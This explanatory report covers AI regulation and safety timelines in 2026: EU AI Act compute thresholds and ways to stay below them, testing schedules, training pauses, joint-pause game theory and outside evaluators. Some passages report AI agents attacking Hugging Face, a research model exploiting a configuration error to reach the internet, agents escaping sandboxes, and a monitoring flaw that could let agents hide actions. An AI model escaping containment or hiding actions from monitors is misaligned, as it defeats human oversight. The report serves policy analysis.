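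A developer can lower the total through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission lets the developer leave out the computation used to train the larger model, but computation used to generate private examples for the smaller one still counts. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP for internal research, distil it into a product with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and keep the product below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the product if its capabilities were close enough to those of the most advanced models, but the company wouldn't have to notify the Commission about it merely because of the larger model's training.

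The rules also leave a gap when independent companies split the training of a model. When another firm modifies a general-purpose model, the Commission normally treats it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and Company B adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the threshold. But neither company would have to notify the Commission under the usual tests, because Company A stayed below the threshold and Company B used less than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that would normally make it a provider.

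The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission can look at what a modification changed. It would also treat Company B's work as Company A's if B was acting on A's behalf. A deliberate arrangement between the two would therefore be risky. The gap matters more for companies that build on one another's models without planning to avoid the law.

There is no good evidence that leading developers have limited their training to stay below 10^25 FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass that threshold within months. A frontier developer would give up too much by staying below a threshold that dates from 2023. It is more plausible that a smaller firm would stay below it, if the firm could stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP with little loss of quality.

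Researchers could check whether unusually many models fall just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it. Economists use the same method to study how people respond to tax thresholds. It would be difficult to apply here because outside estimates of training compute are often very uncertain, and even a provider's own estimate can be off by 30%. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would help to identify models above the threshold but not those just below it.

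The Commission can also move the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technical progress, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. As of April, the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments, according to Bertuzzi. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a firm whose next model will use 2 × 10^25 FLOP might never need to do its compliance work, so it has the same reason to delay that work as a firm that expects the date to be postponed.

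### Why training compute is a poor clock

A compute threshold works best if newer and more dangerous models always need more training compute, which is often but not always true. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation developers use, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Epoch explained that OpenAI had got better results from giving a smaller model additional training, especially in reasoning, than from another very large pre-training run.

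A threshold set between the compute used for GPT-4.5 and for GPT-5 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which is newer and generally more capable. Epoch expected the decline in compute to be temporary, but even one such case shows that a developer can advance the frontier without using more compute. This is a problem for any law that treats compute as a stand-in for capability. GPT-5 may still fall under the EU's rules, since OpenAI could have used less compute than for GPT-4.5 and still have passed 10^25 FLOP.

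Training compute still has practical advantages because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity. Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but they require an existing model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. It therefore makes sense for the EU to combine a compute presumption with a power to designate other models, provided that the Commission uses that power.

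Developers have also used compute to schedule safety tests. They based their promises on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw amount for better training methods. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, each operation counts as two. Developers aimed to retest a model before its capabilities had grown too much since the last test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required them at every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. In May 2024 Google DeepMind set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. During a tenfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's rule would have called for three rounds of tests (at 2, 4 and 8 times the starting amount), and the other two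 companies' compute rules would have called for one each.

These schedules were more demanding than a single test before release, and the calendar intervals covered improvements that might not show up in an estimate of compute. But they were hard to keep to. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it had finished one round a few days after its three-month deadline. The delay probably made little difference to safety, but it showed that a fixed interval can force testers to choose between finishing late and rushing.

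Anthropic then changed its policy to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and it has since rewritten the policy again. OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in April 2025. Its new framework tied evaluations mainly to planned releases, significant changes in how it deployed a model, and large jumps in capability. This focuses effort on important decisions and avoids repeating tests on a model that has barely changed. But the developer decides which changes are significant, whereas anyone with the compute figures could have checked whether it tested at each doubling.

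### The first disputes over compliance

California's law, SB 53, made a developer's voluntary safety framework enforceable by the state. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

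OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An accusation by a campaign group doesn't establish a violation, but the dispute shows that the law gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises in future, because critics can check precise ones.

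OpenAI and Anthropic contacted the European Commission before enforcement began. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies privately told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before the incidents became public. Commission officials said they expected more information and would decide whether to take formal steps.

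The Commission first used its new power to request information in late August 2026, less than a month after gaining it. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

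That second group is the best available indication of how many providers were unready. More than a year after the duty took effect, at least 30 companies hadn't published the summary. Some may have had a lawful reason, because a provider whose only models date from before August 2025 has until August 2027 to publish one. A compliance rate can't be calculated without the companies' names and the total number of providers.

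Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about safety and security rather than training content. The Commission hadn't published the list of companies, and their answers aren't public.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had received requests for information. The requests covered incidents their AI agents had caused, along with security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The site calls this an investigation, but it describes only requests for information. Both companies had signed the code of practice. Their earlier briefings show that they were cooperating, but not whether their safeguards met the Act's requirements.

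The incidents also raised the question of when the duties begin for a model still in testing. Punto Informatico reports that, according to some legal experts, the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

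The legal experts' argument is reasonable because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission can point to the duty to notify it before training is complete, which would make little sense if the Act didn't cover a model until its release. But a duty to notify early doesn't prove that every other duty starts early. If a company challenges the Commission's view, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether an escape from a test can bring forward the date the rules apply.

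## Safety promises and training pauses that developers dated themselves

Developers also set dates for safety measures without any law requiring them to. Just over half of the organisations that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety policy did so by the deadline, many of them in the final week. Pauses in training are much harder to check than published policies, because usually only the developer knows when a training run stopped, when it restarted and whether the reason for stopping still applies.

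### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the deadline as the next AI summit in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the signatories had almost nine months.

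| Position when the Paris summit opened | Organisations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one after signing | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | 6 |
| Published a draft | xAI | 1 |
| No framework on METR's list in March 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 6 |

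The list is *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The table leaves out organisations that signed later and had less notice. They brought the number of signatories to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The deadline seems to have strongly affected when organisations published. Of the six that published after signing, all but Naver did so between 3 and 10 February 2025. The programmers in Kim's study mostly missed their dates, but nobody was watching them. In this case, two governments had published the signatories' names, and a company that arrived in Paris without a framework risked embarrassment. These companies might still have published frameworks without a deadline.

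xAI met the deadline only in form. Its draft of 10 February applied to future models that weren't yet in development, and it promised a revised version within three months. That date, 10 May, passed without one. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline. The promise was voluntary, so no regulator could penalise xAI for the delay or the other six for publishing nothing. Some of those six also had less to write about, because not every signatory trains models near the frontier.

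### The dated goals in Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause and introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals. Anthropic hopes publishing the goals will push its departments to work together on them. The company also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

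Seven dated promises fell due by 4 December 2026. The results below come from the roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished or changed.

| Promise | Target date in 2026 | Result, by Anthropic's account | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March | Nothing, because the report is internal |
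| Set a follow-up goal on data or announce that it won't | 11 May | Announced on 5 May that it wouldn't | The announcement |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Recorded as done on 2 April, with two projects | The choice of projects |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | Only Anthropic's description |
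| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September | Built and tried on live systems | Only Anthropic's description |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July | Recorded as done on 8 July | The published framework |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October | Partly done, then retired on 19 October | The constitution and published test results |

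Anthropic moved one date ten days before it arrived. It wanted the people working on the secure environment to focus on a broader effort to harden its systems, which it expected to improve safety more. It later built test environments and measured how much they slowed work, but gave little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan.

The constitution goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution, its public document on how it wants Claude to behave. It had also planned to test its own safety arguments thoroughly, for example by seeing whether its methods could expose models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did less of this testing than it had intended, and it stopped the routine data checks because they had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. That is a fair reason to drop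 a redundant check, though a couple of samples could miss a rare problem. Anthropic hasn't yet replaced the goal.

Anthropic completed another goal early. It had until 1 January 2027 to build an automated system that could get around its safeguards at least as well as outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The comparisons covered safeguards against biological weapons but not chemical ones, which the goal had also mentioned. Anthropic has not yet published the detailed results.

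In this record, Anthropic admits some shortfalls rather than marking every goal as met. But it set the goals, did the work and judged the results itself. Where the work is secret, outsiders can confirm little more than that a date passed.

### How the 2026 pauses were meant to end

The pauses began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

| Developer and month | What it paused | How the pause was to end | Position on 4 December 2026 |
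|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its largest planned run also stayed on hold | After two weeks for the first part | Over. The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier training environments | In stages | Resumed in stages |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | When it had further safeguards | Over. Training resumed on 1 October |
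| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | In January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied | Still in force |

OpenAI's September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped in several ways, and one of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI made repairs and resumed training after 11 days.

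The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days before that, people outside the company could reasonably have believed that training was still on hold. A rival deciding whether to slow down too, for example, could have relied on a pause that had already ended.

It's also hard to tell whether the safeguards were good enough on 1 October. The agents' escapes show that OpenAI tested its defences seriously. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

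### Anthropic's delay until January

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced the longest of the pauses. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The company will wait longer if progress by January falls short, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the pause as one of several voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants.

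January is therefore a lower bound, like Anthropic's "not sooner than" retirement dates. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) correctly uses "until at least January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives a fixed length in its title, although the passage it quotes says "at least six weeks".

Anthropic says it has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

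Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research runs have continued, however, and will make up some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November and had once held back another, Mythos, for about four months. Customers have noticed little so far because the delayed model wouldn't have been available to them yet.

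### Why a joint pause with a known last day can unravel

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone. A joint pause would set each company back less because neither would fall behind the other, but announcing its last day in advance could undermine it.

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to stop training for six weeks, and each decides every week whether to keep the agreement. The table shows made-up payoffs for one week, with A's first.

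| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A trains** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the earlier example of two firms considering a costly safeguard, each wanted to act if the other did. This case is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by training whether B pauses (5 rather than 3) or trains (1 rather than 0), and the same is true of B. Yet both would rather pause together for six weeks, worth 18 each, than both train for six weeks, worth 6 each.

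Repeating the choice can help, because A can threaten to resume training if B does. But A needs a later week to carry out the threat, and there is none after week six, so both developers train that week. In week five, both already expect to train the following week whatever happens, so the threat deters neither of them and they train then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, and if both developers follow it, the pause never starts.

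Uncertainty about the end can rescue the agreement. Suppose that after each week there is a chance *d* that the pause lasts another week, and that each developer pauses until the other trains, then trains for good. Keeping the agreement is worth

3 / (1 − *d*),

while breaking it brings 5 this week and 1 in each later week, or

5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking it when *d* is one half or more. If *d* is 5/6, the pause lasts six weeks on average, the same as the fixed one, but keeping it is now worth 18 and breaking it is worth 10. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because a developer that expects its rival to train should train as well.

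Reputation can also help, even when everyone knows the last day. Suppose A thinks there is a chance *q* that B will keep pausing for as long as A does, and that otherwise B will train from the start. If B is the trustworthy kind, A earns 20 by pausing for five weeks and training in the sixth, but only 10 by training at once. If B isn't, pausing in the first week costs A 1. So A should begin by pausing if

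10*q* > 1 − *q*,

which is true when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. An untrustworthy B also has a reason to behave well for a while, so that A keeps pausing. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson worked out the full argument in 1982. In this version, though, A still plans to break the agreement in the last week, so a little trust can save most of the pause but not necessarily all of it.

Real developers also have to deal with one another after a pause ends. In the example, a developer gains 2 by cheating in the last week. If it would lose more than that through damaged trust, departing staff or a tougher regulator, it should keep its word to the end. This reply is weakest if developers believe that a few weeks' lead could decide the race, because the winner might not need anyone's trust afterwards.

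All these replies depend on each developer being able to see what the other is doing. If A can train secretly for six weeks, B can't respond in time, whether or not the last day is known.

### When the developer decides that the pause is over

A conditional end avoids a known last day, but it leaves someone to decide whether the condition has been met. In Anthropic's case, the rule is roughly

end of pause = the later of January and the day Anthropic is satisfied.

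Anthropic's minimum pause length makes its promise stronger than a condition alone would, because it stops an impatient developer from declaring itself ready after a few days. For this to work, the pause must last until the later of two dates: the end of the minimum period and the day the condition is met. The Commission's first plan for the EU's high-risk rules instead used the *earlier* of two dates, so that late standards couldn't postpone the duties indefinitely.

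Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The newsletter does accept that there was a delay. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore good evidence of the delay, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether Anthropic should start training in January.

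Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to judge themselves ready. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position. A developer could limit its own discretion if, before the pause ends, it published the tests it must pass and let someone else report the results.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme of this kind for several developers at once. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, which pause related work. The developers then analyse the danger, add precautions and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or law. The last two best address the problem of developers judging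 themselves, but an auditor would need developers to trust it with their secrets, and the legal version would need governments willing to act.

### Proposals for slowing down together

The 2026 proposals contain few calendar dates. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordinating among democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk now, because researchers can learn far more from today's models.

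In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better versions of themselves. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. He calls the company's measures experiments and says the wait may grow.

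Even with a period of 14 days, people could dispute which work is exempt, because improving a model's alignment can also make it more useful. Anthropic currently decides which work qualifies for the exemption.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It wants a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, so every date would depend on that proof. According to UA.News, OpenAI doesn't say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. It suggests tracking models' intelligence through perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, but its chief scientist concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently.

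Anthropic has set the two nearest calendar dates, both for publishing documents. By 15 December 2026, it plans to propose how governments can support independent evaluators, including who pays them and how they stay independent. By 15 January 2027, it will publish either a policy for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in September. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker that earns money from the AI race, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while this debate is public.

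Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The two mainly disagree about how much time safety needs. If a year or two is enough, the American lead over China might provide much of it. Lifland expects safety to need many years, more than any American lead could provide, so he thinks a deal with China is probably essential.

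Competition law is a more immediate obstacle to a common date. Rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination need government support. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) observed in August that the leading companies seemed to be slowing down without any formal agreement. Anthropic's November delay didn't depend on one either. Siegler thought a formal agreement could be built on a White House plan to vet models before release or on an industry standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

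### What outside evaluators can see

Companies have made more progress on outside evaluators than on coordinated slowing. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using outside evaluators but gave no date, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove certain confidential information.

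METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Readers can see in general terms what is missing, but they can't check much of METR's reasoning.

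The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the promise of employee-like access excellent but thinks the companies haven't kept it in full. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the arrangement before it began, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's right to publish without approval answers part of this, because it lets METR embarrass Anthropic. But METR can't stop a training run, and it lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor, the comparison Amodei uses.

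A pause may be easier to verify than research acceleration. To confirm Anthropic's delay, METR would need to report only whether pretraining began before January and whether the model passed security and alignment tests chosen beforehand. It could publish a start date and a list of passes and failures without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Two developers that each had such an evaluator could also check whether the other was keeping a joint pause, if the evaluators reported every week rather than after the pause ended.
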